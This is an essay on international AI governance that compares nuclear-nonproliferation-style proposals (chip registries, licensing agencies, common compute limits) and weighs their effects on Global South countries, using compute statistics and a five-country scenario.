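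The penalty works partly because AI chips become outdated within a few years, whereas plutonium keeps for thousands. A country that bought its chips, passed inspection and then cheated would soon need to buy new ones.

Belfield proposes reaching this arrangement in four phases. The United States and its allies could justify the first three simply as better enforcement of existing controls.

1. **A registry.** Each advanced chip receives a unique identity, and producers, sellers and resellers report every transfer. Belfield thinks reports from six companies would be enough to begin with: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
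2. **A chain of custody.** A paper trail shows who is responsible for each chip at every stage. If one goes missing, its last recorded holder has to answer for it. Auditors check suppliers at random.
3. **Controls inside the chip.** A computer can send the chip a coded challenge and time the reply, which arrives late if smugglers have moved the chip to another continent. Other controls would slow the connections between chips, so that a buyer could not join them into a large cluster, or would make a chip work only while an outside party keeps renewing its permit.
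4. **Conditional exports.** The members withhold advanced chips from states that do not take part in the agency.

The renewable permit is more intrusive than anything in the NPT. An IAEA inspector can report a violation but cannot switch off a reactor, while a permit issuer could shut down a data center in another country. Belfield also describes a version in which a large training run cannot start until several parties approve it, which he compares to distributing a veto. He presents this as a way to discourage smuggling, but if enough governments held a veto, it could also restrain the leading developers.

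The scheme depends on there being few sellers, and by that measure AI is easier to control than nuclear technology. Belfield reports that each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three companies, and several have only one. Nearly all the crucial companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield and his co-authors estimated that the controls would cover less than 1 percent of high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips.

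Despite its name, the agreement borrows little from the NPT except Article III. It has no counterpart to the 1967 cutoff date. States outside the leading group would not renounce frontier AI the way the NPT's non-nuclear-weapon states renounced the bomb, and the leaders would not promise to give anything up. The agreement looks more like a supplier group with an inspectorate, and Belfield lists the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Zangger Committee as related arrangements.

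### The "unfair divide"

Belfield expects critics to attack the agreement, as they attack the NPT, for creating an "unfair divide" between states that are allowed to have a dangerous capability and states that are not. He thinks large chip buyers without effective rules on frontier AI, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, could resent it. He also concedes that it would encourage smuggling and domestic chip industries, and that China might find it hostile.

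He replies that the divide already exists. American export controls affect the whole world market, and when he wrote, they had so much support in both US parties that he expected them to last for the foreseeable future. They denied China advanced chips, while his agreement would at least give any state that could verify its assurances a way to regain access. On this view, his agreement should be compared with the existing controls, because free trade in advanced chips is not a realistic alternative.

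Belfield's argument is fairly strong as a claim about consequences. A country is better off with a published test it can pass than depending on the changing preferences of one foreign government. Events since 2024 support him, though they also show that the controls were less fixed than he thought. In 2025 Washington approved large sales of advanced chips to the Emirates and Saudi Arabia through deals it negotiated with each, and that December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful chip the controls had blocked. These buyers got better terms by bargaining, but countries with less money and influence would probably do better under a general rule.

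The reply does not address whether the divide is fair. Jaswant Singh complained that the NPT's indefinite extension legitimized an inequality, and his complaint would apply just as well to a treaty that turned American trade policy into international law. It would also be harder for China to get back in than Belfield suggests, since he expects the agency that issues the certificates to start without China.

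The penalty would also fall unequally, even though the test is the same for everyone. The members could withhold chips from Kenya if it failed, but if the United States failed, some other country would have to withhold chips from the home of Nvidia. Taiwan and the Netherlands could do it in principle, because Nvidia's chips come from Taiwanese factories that use Dutch machines. But Belfield doubts that allies could defy the United States to build frontier AI without it, partly because the East Asian ones rely on American protection against China.

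Belfield's paper also proposes that the United States and its allies pool frontier training in a joint project, which would come much closer to the NPT's division. He considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable. Alliance with Washington would then matter more than certification in determining who builds the most capable models.

### Chips for Peace

O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) proposes a bargain modeled on Eisenhower's 1953 speech, in which states would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits, and stopping nonmembers from undermining either effort.

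Companies in member states could keep developing frontier AI if their governments held them to common safety standards. O'Keefe wants these standards to cover only catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or the loss of control over AI agents. He looks mainly at what a model can do, whereas Belfield relies on the amount of compute. Each country's own law would still govern models without dangerous capabilities, and monitoring the largest computing providers would show governments who might be building models that have them.

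O'Keefe is much more specific than Article IV of the NPT about what the other states would receive. He would oblige the states that gain most from frontier AI to contribute, and would let recipients choose among cash, training, reserved computing capacity, subsidized use of models, and help adapting them to local needs. He notes that China may make offers with fewer conditions, and that many in the Global South think the IAEA's programs have fallen short of their promises. He therefore wants the likely recipients to lead in defining the benefits and to help shape the whole package from the start.

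Some benefits cannot be taken back, because a country could accept chips and model weights (the trained parameters that make a model work), leave the agreement and keep them. O'Keefe therefore wants benefits that help a country only while it stays in the agreement. That favors giving countries access to AI over letting them own it, so even a member that follows the rules might have to keep using AI on other countries' terms. Countries that buy reactor fuel because exporters will not sell them an enrichment plant are in much the same position.

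States that refuse to join would face export controls on chips, and perhaps on cloud computing and the weights of high-risk models. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion and losing access to both hardware and software. O'Keefe goes further than Belfield by proposing that members try to prevent nonmembers from "developing or possessing" high-risk systems except on terms the members set. So the agreement would divide states by what they may possess, as the NPT does, although most states could move out of the restricted group by joining.

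How many countries could join depends on whether membership is limited to democracies, which O'Keefe leaves open. If it is, an authoritarian state with excellent safety rules would still be shut out because of its form of government. O'Keefe also recognizes that a club without China would be seriously weakened if China built its own supply of advanced chips.

O'Keefe acknowledges two other weaknesses. First, the plan works best if private companies do most of the development, because governments will be slower to regulate models they build for their own security agencies. The NPT has the same gap, since its safeguards don't cover the nuclear-weapon states' military programs. Second, he says nobody yet knows whether inspectors could verify compliance at an acceptable cost. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, are more confident. They argue that governments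 can constrain frontier development in ways that independent auditors can check.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization, which Belfield regards as the closest substantive proposal to his own. Their organization would certify jurisdictions, while Belfield's would monitor individual companies and data centers. Trager's group modeled theirs on the UN agencies for civil aviation and shipping and on the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering.

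The organization would judge whether a country's own regulators apply the international standards. Companies in certified countries could develop frontier AI under those regulators. Members would refuse to import goods that uncertified countries made using AI, and could also refuse to export specialized chips to those countries. For most governments, the main benefit would be continued trade.

This intrudes less on sovereignty than sending foreign inspectors into company data centers. But it tests how well a country is administered as well as how dangerous its AI is, and that could count against poor countries. The Financial Action Task Force's lists of deficient countries have consisted mostly of developing ones, many of which handle little of the world's dirty money. And because the import ban would cover ordinary goods, a country with no frontier developer could lose export markets because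 of how it regulates a technology it only uses.

Belfield also points out that, unlike the IAEA, which has the NPT, the aviation, shipping and money-laundering bodies have no nonproliferation treaty behind them. But Trager and colleagues add chip controls, which would serve some of the same purpose as a treaty, so the designs differ mostly in whom the inspectors examine.

### Nonproliferation without a bargain

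*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) applies the word "nonproliferation" mainly to terrorists and other "rogue actors". Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They want governments to track advanced chips roughly as they track fissile material, protect model weights from theft, and make sure companies build safeguards against misuse into their models.

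Neither the United States nor China would need a certificate to develop frontier AI. Each would restrain the other by threatening to sabotage any project it feared would soon give its rival a decisive advantage. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, doubt that it would be stable. It works only if governments can monitor and damage one another's projects, and Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high.

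All states would benefit from keeping such systems away from terrorists. But a state's influence over frontier AI would depend on its ability to threaten the leading states, which most states lack. The NPT at least obliges the five recognized nuclear-weapon states to negotiate disarmament with the other parties, though they have done so poorly.

### The same limit for everyone

Some proposals take verification and export controls from the nuclear system but reject any privileged class. Under a draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict dangerous research and the scale of AI training, while people kept access to current, safe AI. The two countries would start it, and its limits would bind them too. Scher and Barnett, who both worked on the draft, are at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit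 whose researchers think superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a limit could be enforced. Regulators would set a ceiling on training compute, chips would block training above it, and a registry would record where the chips were. The paper cites the NPT as a precedent, but a single ceiling for every country is closer to another of its examples, the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons for all its members.

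The leaders might not agree. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, a paper from the University of Oxford, finds no clear case in which major powers restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. It suggests reconsidering an international monopoly, which many scholars and officials favored for nuclear technology in the 1940s. A monopoly would need less invasive monitoring, but states might have to give up some sovereignty. The paper concludes that it is too soon to say which approach is most feasible.

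### An agency without a treaty

Other proposals borrow only the IAEA model. A policy brief for T20 Brasil, the think-tank forum attached to Brazil's 2024 presidency of the G20, recommends an International Data-Based Systems Agency within the UN ("data-based systems" is its preferred term for AI). The brief rejects an expert panel like the one on climate change because such a panel cannot enforce anything. It also rejects the civil aviation model because aviation, unlike AI, is a self-contained industry.

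The new agency would set standards based on human rights, monitor them and decide which systems may be sold. Developing countries would get technical assistance, more investment in their ability to build and use AI, and easier access to data. Nobody would have a reserved right to develop frontier AI. However, the recommendations do not specify who would sit on the agency's board, and the IAEA's unequal seats came from its own Statute, not the NPT.

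Governments have taken up a cautious version of the idea. On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signatories want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to share reports of serious incidents and ensure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

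The call borrows standards and verification from the IAEA, but not enforcement. The IAEA's Board can report a violator to the UN Security Council, while the institution proposed in the call would only bring governments together to talk. The signatories propose no limit on who may develop frontier AI and no penalty for a state that stays out. They say that oversight should not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits.

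Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries signed at the launch, including Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission. Among them were the leaders of Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, and a minister from the Emirates. The United States and China did not sign. Of the five places that Belfield says dominate the chip supply, only the Netherlands signed, so the first signatories could not have enforced a chip agreement. The vagueness probably helped win wide support, because no leader had to accept a limit on their own country or impose one on another.

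More than 30 countries, most of them European, had signed by mid-October, according to *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026). Konstantinos Komaitis, who writes on internet governance, supports the testing but doubts the need for a central institution. No single body runs the internet. One organization develops technical standards, others allocate addresses, and security teams around the world have exchanged warnings through a common forum since 1990. He would build up testing institutes in many countries and make their results comparable, so that a researcher in Nairobi could catch problems with local languages or public services that an evaluator in Silicon Valley would miss.

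A network of institutes without a global overseer would spread the power to judge AI more widely than the power to build it. But Komaitis wants institutes to earn accreditation before they handle frontier systems, to show that they have the skills and security for it. Rich countries would find that easier, so the network could still have an upper tier of inspectors.

Governments may build something closer to Komaitis's network than to a single agency. Klein and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, expect a "regime complex", several institutions that each cover part of the problem. The nuclear system grew that way too. In AI, a UN body might distribute benefits while a club of chip exporters decided who could buy chips. Countries outside the club would again have no vote on the conditions that affected them most.

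### How the terms compare

The T20 Brasil brief and the Finnish and Norwegian call borrow only from the IAEA. Belfield, O'Keefe, and Trager and colleagues add a penalty for states that stay outside, so their plans also resemble Article III of the NPT and the supplier groups. None of these proposals contains a permanent list of privileged states like the one in Article IX. The nearest equivalents are Belfield's joint project for US allies and a democracies-only version of Chips for Peace, because a state could not join either just by making its AI safer.

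| Proposal | Who may develop frontier AI | Test | What other states receive | What happens to states that refuse | What it borrows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield: International AI Agency and Secure Chips Agreement | Companies in certified states; in a later proposal, a joint project of US allies | Compliance with the agency's safeguards | Advanced chips once certified; training and computing infrastructure | They cannot buy advanced chips in large quantities | IAEA, NPT Article III, supplier groups |
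| O'Keefe: Chips for Peace | Companies in member states, under national regulation | Common safety standards; possibly also democracy | Subsidized models, computing capacity, training or cash | Export controls; members that cheat risk expulsion | IAEA, supplier groups, and a line between members and nonmembers over possession |
| Trager and colleagues: International AI Organization | Companies in certified countries | Quality of national regulation | Continued trade | Bans on their AI-related goods; possible chip controls | Mostly aviation, shipping and money-laundering bodies |
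| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang: *Superintelligence Strategy* | The great powers, under threat of sabotage | Ability to deter rivals | Less danger from terrorists with AI | No treaty to refuse; chip controls target rogue actors | Tracking of fissile material, nuclear deterrence |
| Scher and colleagues: agreement led by the United States and China | Nobody above an agreed scale | Size of the training run and type of research | Continued use of current, safe AI | They face a coalition led by both powers | Verification, with one limit for all |
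| T20 Brasil: International Data-Based Systems Agency | Anyone, subject to market approval | Standards based on human rights | Technical assistance, investment and data | Their systems could lack market approval | IAEA only |
| Finland and Norway's call | Anyone | None for states; independent testing of models | Scientific expertise and trusted evaluation | Nothing | IAEA only, without its enforcement |

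## Would an AI body have to sort states into two classes?

Most of the proposals would leave the same few countries building frontier AI, even without a permanent list of privileged states. Legal and factual splits between states are easy to confuse. A split is legal when the rules give some states a right and deny it to others. It is factual when one rule applies to everyone, but states start from such different positions that only some can use it.

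The NPT sorts states into two classes by law, but a divide can also come from capability alone, as it does in spaceflight. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 leaves every state free to explore and use space, yet only about a dozen have put a satellite into orbit on their own rocket. The treaty does not list those states, and India and Iran joined the group without an amendment.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration sorted countries into three legal tiers for buying advanced AI chips. Close allies could buy them almost freely, and China and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy practically none. The rest, including India, the United Arab Emirates and Kenya, faced caps. Defenders said the caps hardly mattered, since most AI data centers were in the United States and the top tier anyway. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argued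 that this grossly understated the harm. Malaysia had been on track to become the world's third-largest data center country by 2026, and India, Indonesia and the Emirates had built their AI plans around getting more chips. The defenders were using the existing gap in data centers to excuse a legal divide, an argument least convincing to a country that is about to catch up. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply with most of it.

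Some rules are formally open to everyone but still favor a few. Any IAEA member can in theory earn a designated Board seat by becoming advanced enough in nuclear technology, but the seats rarely change hands. An AI license could have the same effect if it required, say, protection against foreign spies that only a few companies could afford.

The difference matters mainly because a legal split is harder to undo. A country can end a factual split by catching up, but a legal split lasts until the privileged states agree to change the text. A legal split also makes the inequality look legitimate, as Singh complained. But a factual split isn't always better for the have-nots. Nigeria and Mexico could ask for a clause on peaceful technology because they were giving something up by signing. A country that merely cannot afford the chips has given up nothing, so it isn't owed anything in return.

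### What would count as possessing frontier AI?

The NPT's drafters could sort states by whether they had exploded a nuclear device, an event that instruments in other countries can usually detect. No similarly clear and detectable event occurs when a company finishes training an AI model.

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the American defense scholars Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that a nuclear weapon's strategic value is close to all or nothing, because even a crude, old one transforms its owner's position. They think AI is more like engines or electricity because its value rises gradually with its performance. They allow that superintelligence could change this by giving its creator a lasting lead, but they consider the idea unproven.

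An AI treaty would therefore need a numerical threshold in place of the NPT's criterion, a past nuclear explosion. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and Belfield's threshold for notifying governments is ten times higher. Either number would miss some capable models. Stanford HAI (2026) reports in its AI Index that the open model OLMo 3.1 Think does about as well on several benchmarks as xAI's Grok 4, which has nearly 90 times as many parameters. OLMo's developers achieved this by choosing their training data more carefully.

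The threshold would also go out of date quickly. According to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, total capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. A bomb built to a 1945 design would still be a nuclear weapon today, but today's frontier model will be ordinary in a year or two. A fixed threshold would soon bar the lower class from building models that were ordinary in the upper class. If the threshold rose, somebody would have to decide every year where the upper class began.

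In AI, moreover, the possessors are companies. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. As Eoin McNamara (2024) points out in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, governments tightly control nuclear weapons, but Washington has much less control over the leading AI companies.

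It isn't obvious which country a company's AI belongs to. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) distinguish the country where a firm has its headquarters from the country where the work takes place. Swiss companies hold nine positions in their map of the AI supply chain, but only one of these activities happens in Switzerland. Vietnam hosts four positions, though its companies hold only one. Liu and Turobov warn that neither connection by itself gives a government control. A treaty that classed states by possession would have to choose between headquarters and location, and the choice would matter a great deal to a country like the Emirates, which hopes to host data centers for American companies.

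AI also has far more civilian uses than nuclear technology. Countries that gave up the bomb could still have reactors, and Horowitz and Kahn note that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. An AI model that helps a hospital may also help somebody design a weapon, so a state that renounced such models would lose much more than a weapon. It would lose less if it could still use other countries' models, but it would then depend on those countries, which is also a risk of O'Keefe's plan.

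Finally, anyone with the weights can copy a model. Making a nuclear weapon requires special materials such as plutonium, whose traces inspectors can detect even in tiny amounts. Afina and Lewis (2023) argue in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that AI, by contrast, is essentially software and would be difficult or impossible to contain, especially once developers publish it. The five nuclear-weapon states promise never to transfer their weapons. A government could not make the same promise about AI unless it stopped its companies from releasing open-weight models.

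### How far the critics' case goes

Horowitz and Kahn conclude that nonproliferation is the wrong framework for AI. They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can get. They think AI has no equivalent, because smugglers move restricted chips to China, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the need for chips. In their view, export controls only buy time. They would rather imitate bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which manage the safe use of technologies that many countries already have. Afina and Lewis suggest regulating AI products somewhat as the United States regulates medicines, alongside an international panel to gather evidence.

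The claim about chips looks too strong at the end of 2026. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate that Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia this year. The contrast with nuclear materials is also weaker than it sounds. Many countries have uranium ore, but few can enrich it, just as few can make advanced chips.

Horowitz and Kahn argue more persuasively that if free models slightly behind the frontier suffice for most business and military purposes, a country loses little when others refuse to sell it the newest chips. The drafters of an AI treaty would then gain little from legally dividing states into two classes, because they could not define the upper class for long or stop the lower class from getting the AI it needed.

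The nuclear comparison can still be useful when the technologies differ. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to give advice about AI. She finds that writers use the comparison in several ways that do not require AI to resemble a bomb. They borrow concepts such as deterrence and notice where these need changing. They learn what to avoid, and they take radical ideas more seriously because governments once discussed similar ones, such as an international monopoly on dangerous nuclear activities.

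In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled nuclear materials. The Soviet Union rejected it. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study is among the 43, think the Soviets saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They infer that rivals will not regard an AI plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead. That inference does not depend on whether AI leaves physical traces.

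Hatz's review covers only studies that set out to draw lessons from the nuclear case and excludes those that discuss the analogy without engaging closely with nuclear history or theory, so it was unlikely to show that the analogy is useless. It does show what lessons researchers draw from the comparison, and critics who list differences between uranium and software don't address most of them.

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (2026), Christina Krawec looks for an AI counterpart to each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to check on states. Independent researchers could soon build a public database of news, company announcements and shipping records about AI, because they would need nobody's permission. Getting developers to report voluntarily would take more persuasion. Krawec rates itemized inventories of the hardware in each data center as hard to achieve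 for now, since they would require an agency with the power to demand them. But inspectors could count chips the same way in every country, so an agency could use this tool without adopting the NPT's two classes of states.

### Who has the computing power?

An agency with identical rules for every country would still begin in a world where AI compute is very unequally distributed. Companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so customs records show roughly where the chips go next. Using these records and data on domestic production, Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 was in the United States and about 10 percent was in China, including chips China makes itself. The remaining 18 percent was in all other countries combined.

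The American lead is growing. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, citing the same research, that the United States took 78 percent of new compute in the first half of 2026. China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are weaker models. The Federal Reserve (2026) reports that the United States also leads in planned investment, with China second and other economies, notably Europe, behind.

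China's share depends on the measure. Epoch AI put it at 15 percent in May 2025, based on the performance of known clusters of AI chips. It put the share owned by Chinese companies at the end of that year, leaving out smuggled chips, at just over 5 percent. Smuggling may explain much of the difference between that figure and 10 percent. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought China the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s (an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit) through 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median would be about 4 percent of the 17.1 million in Stanford HAI's worldwide count.

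Other countries are also far from equal. In 2024 Vili Lehdonvirta, Bóxī Wú and Zoe Hawkins counted the "regions" of the big public cloud companies, the groups of data centers from which they rent out computing, and sorted countries by the chips on offer. "Compute North" countries had chips suited to training models, "Compute South" countries had chips suited mainly to running them, and "Compute Desert" countries had no AI chips to rent. According to the account of the census in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes 2026), only 39 countries had any cloud region and only 30 had regions with GPUs, the main type of AI chip. The United States and China together had 49 GPU regions, and the other 28 countries had 52.

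By these numbers, more than 160 UN members are in the desert. But the numbers make the rest of the world look better supplied than it is. The census counted regions, not chips, so a small site counted the same as a huge one. It also covered only public clouds, not the private clusters where companies train many of their frontier models.

The gap in models is much smaller than the gap in chips. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, considers open-weight models one of the most viable routes to independent AI capacity for the Global South, because countries can run smaller versions on ordinary servers and adapt them.

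Gomes acknowledges that this route has limits. Between late 2022 and late 2024 the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold, but training new models still takes enormous resources. Countries that rely on free models also need foreign companies to keep releasing them. A government that can download a model almost as good as the best one is in a much stronger position than a country without nuclear weapons, but it has no say in what the next model will be like.

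### Three rules applied to five countries

The following example uses simplified rules and invented dates. Suppose that states sign an AI agreement on 1 January 2027. The example compares where the United States, China, India, the United Arab Emirates and Kenya stand on that date and five years later. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* is a rough guide to the later date. It projects that in 2031 China will have about 15 percent of the world's compute, Europe 5 percent, and all other countries except the United States 11 percent, which leaves about 69 percent for the United States.

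Suppose an AI treaty had a cut-off date like the NPT's, so that a state could have frontier developers only if a company based there had trained a frontier model before the signing. The United States and China would qualify. Dror Poleg, using Epoch AI's database of notable models up to August 2026, shows that the two account for nearly all the estimated compute that has gone into training frontier models. India, the Emirates and Kenya would not qualify, although the Emirates has been training its own open-weight models, the Falcon series, since 2023. The list would depend on how the treaty defined a frontier model. At the EU's threshold of 10^25 calculations, France would probably qualify, and a high enough threshold might exclude China.

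By 2032 the legal classes would be the same, but if compute kept growing 3.3-fold a year, the world would have nearly 400 times as much of it. If the treaty still banned the models of 2026, it would forbid Kenyans to train something they could probably download for free. If the ban moved up with the frontier instead, India and the Emirates still couldn't train frontier models, however many chips they had bought.

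Suppose instead that any state can get a license if an agency certifies its safeguards, and that only certified states may buy advanced chips, as in Belfield's plan. The rule excludes no state by name. Suppose also that the United States, which already has developers and chips, is certified, and that China, which also has developers, stays out at first, as Belfield expects. China would then have no license but would still be close to the frontier, using the chips it already has, those Huawei makes, and smuggled ones. India, the Emirates and Kenya could all apply.

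Five years later the Emirates has probably gained the most, since it can pay for the chips. It might still lack the researchers for a frontier developer of its own and end up mainly hosting foreign companies. India is harder to classify. Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven?*, published in October 2026, describes a data center boom that the government has encouraged with a 20-year tax holiday, while the computing capacity meant for India's own users is badly underused even at subsidized rates. More chips would not solve that problem. Joshi (2026) studied India and the Emirates in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* and concludes that complete self-sufficiency is unrealistic for most countries, but that they need not depend on the United States or China.

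China would lose more over time by staying out. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output could be around 1 percent of Nvidia's by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. China would then struggle to reach the forecast 15 percent of the world's compute in 2031, unless its factories improve much faster or it keeps getting foreign chips, legally or otherwise. If it keeps getting them, the license gives China much less reason to join.

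Kenya would hold a license it could not use, even though it has plentiful geothermal power. In *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, a World Bank study, Lokshin (2026) modeled the trade in computing services across 85 countries and found that production costs differ by only 12 to 20 percent, because hardware makes up most of the cost and its price is much the same everywhere. Modest doubts about a country's regulation, financing or reliability are enough to cancel the advantage of cheap electricity.

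Under the last rule, a common training limit, no company anywhere may use more compute to train a model than the largest run before the signing did. All states are in one legal class, as in the chemical weapons treaty. The leading American companies have to stop where they are, and everyone else may catch up. Gomes cites a finding that hardware costs fall by about 30 percent a year. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion in 2027 would cost about $170 million in 2032. The Emirates could easily afford this, India could if it chose to, and Kenya might manage it with outside help. The license would also allow countries to catch up, but the common limit would make catching up easier.

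Even so, the United States would have most of the world's compute, so its companies could run many more copies of equally capable models and serve most of the customers. A common limit can also act as a cut-off date. If the drafters set it below the size of existing models and let companies keep those models, the United States and perhaps China would have models that nobody else could build under the limit.

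| Country | Cut-off date, 2027 and 2032 | Open license, 2027 | Open license, 2032 | One limit, 2027 | One limit, 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Upper class by law | Certified and at the frontier | Certified and at the frontier | At the limit | At the limit, with most of the world's compute |
| China | Upper class by law | Uncertified but near the frontier | Certified, or short of chips | At or near the limit | At the limit |
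| India | Lower class by law | May apply; no frontier developer | Certified; perhaps a frontier developer | Below the limit | Probably at the limit |
| United Arab Emirates | Lower class by law | May apply; can pay for chips | Certified; perhaps at the frontier | Below the limit | At the limit |
| Kenya | Lower class by law | May apply; cannot afford the chips | Still cannot afford the chips | Below the limit | Below it, unless others help |

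The choice of rule matters most to India and the Emirates, which have the engineers or the money to move up if the law allows it. Kenya would be unlikely to build frontier AI by 2032 under any of the three rules. It has more at stake in how much its companies and hospitals would pay to use other countries' models, and whether a foreign government could cut them off.

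## What do Global South governments object to, and what do they want instead?

Governments in Kenya's position raised these worries themselves in September 2026, at the UN General Assembly's annual debate of national leaders. Speakers mentioned AI in 128 of 194 statements, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). That same week, the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

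The leading AI companies had just changed their position. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called on developers to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow down until safety work and independent oversight catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the idea without giving details, as Stokel-Walker reports in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (2026). Governments of countries with no frontier developer had to work out whether a slowdown would protect them or keep them behind.

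Global South governments combine four separate objections in their speeches. They say that other countries could cut off their access to AI, that other countries write the rules, that they would depend on foreign suppliers even if they had access, and that talk of risk could delay uses of AI they need for development. A body modeled on the nuclear institutions would make some of these problems worse and might ease others.

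### "A new form of gatekeeping"

Ishaq Dar, Pakistan's deputy prime minister and foreign minister, told the Security Council on 23 September that his country took the calls for a slower pace seriously, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping" (Jahangir and Hendrix, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, 2026). He argued that if a few set the pace while restrictions held others back, existing divides would grow and a safety agenda could become a strategy of technological exclusion (Geo News, *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion*, 2026).

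Dar accepted some limits, and in the same speech he wanted humans to stay in control of how fast AI's capabilities grow and of what kind they are. He objected to a limit that binds the followers but lets the leaders choose their own speed. India used the phrase "nuclear apartheid" to condemn a rule already in force, while Dar was warning about one that doesn't exist yet.

Pakistan has particular reason to fear being cut off. In 1990 the United States concluded that it could no longer certify that Pakistan had no nuclear explosive device. Under the Pressler Amendment, it then stopped military aid and withheld fighter aircraft that Pakistan had already paid for. The United States had its reasons, since Pakistan was building a bomb, but a government that has been through this will look first at who can stop the deliveries. Pakistan's defense minister told the Council in 2025 that AI must not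 become a "technological monopoly", according to APP's *At United Nations, Pakistan pushes for UN Charter's oversight of Artificial Intelligence*.

Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, did not want the digital divide to become an AI divide, and asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access to modern technologies. Article IV of the NPT makes a similar promise for nuclear energy, and like Rahman's request, it doesn't specify a supplier or quantity.

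### The Diffusion Rule

Two American decisions have made the fear of losing access more concrete. The first was the AI Diffusion Rule, a three-tier system for advanced chips that the Commerce Department issued in January 2025, a week before Donald Trump took office.

The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan. None of the 18 was in Africa, Latin America, the Middle East, South Asia or Southeast Asia. But the tiers did not simply divide North from South, because Poland, Switzerland and Israel were in the middle tier with India and Kenya. They did not follow the NPT either, since non-nuclear Germany and Japan ranked above nuclear-armed India and Israel.

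A middle-tier country could import roughly 50,000 top chips through 2027, and could double that by signing an agreement with Washington on security and export controls. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips did not count toward the cap. Companies that passed American security checks could buy far more. An American cloud company could build data centers in the middle tier, but it had to keep at least half its computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country. The rule also required licenses to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but not those of open-weight models.

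At first, the cap of 50,000 top chips over three years would have constrained India, Malaysia and the Emirates but not Kenya, which was never going to import that many. But buyers in any middle-tier country would have had to consider that the United States had written the rule alone and could change it.

The Trump administration agreed with this complaint when it rescinded the rule four months later. One of its reasons was that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to "second-tier status". But it did not replace the rule with another general one, so poorer countries lost a published allowance that they could at least have planned around.

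### The June 2026 directive

The second decision concerned access to finished models. *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* (2026), an essay in Pakistan's Express Tribune, reports that the US Commerce Department moved in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from using two frontier AI systems, then restored access at the end of the month, subject to export-control obligations. The ban covered people who already relied on the models, including researchers at universities outside the United States and staff of multinational firms. According to the essay, Washington had never before applied such controls to commercial models already in wide use.

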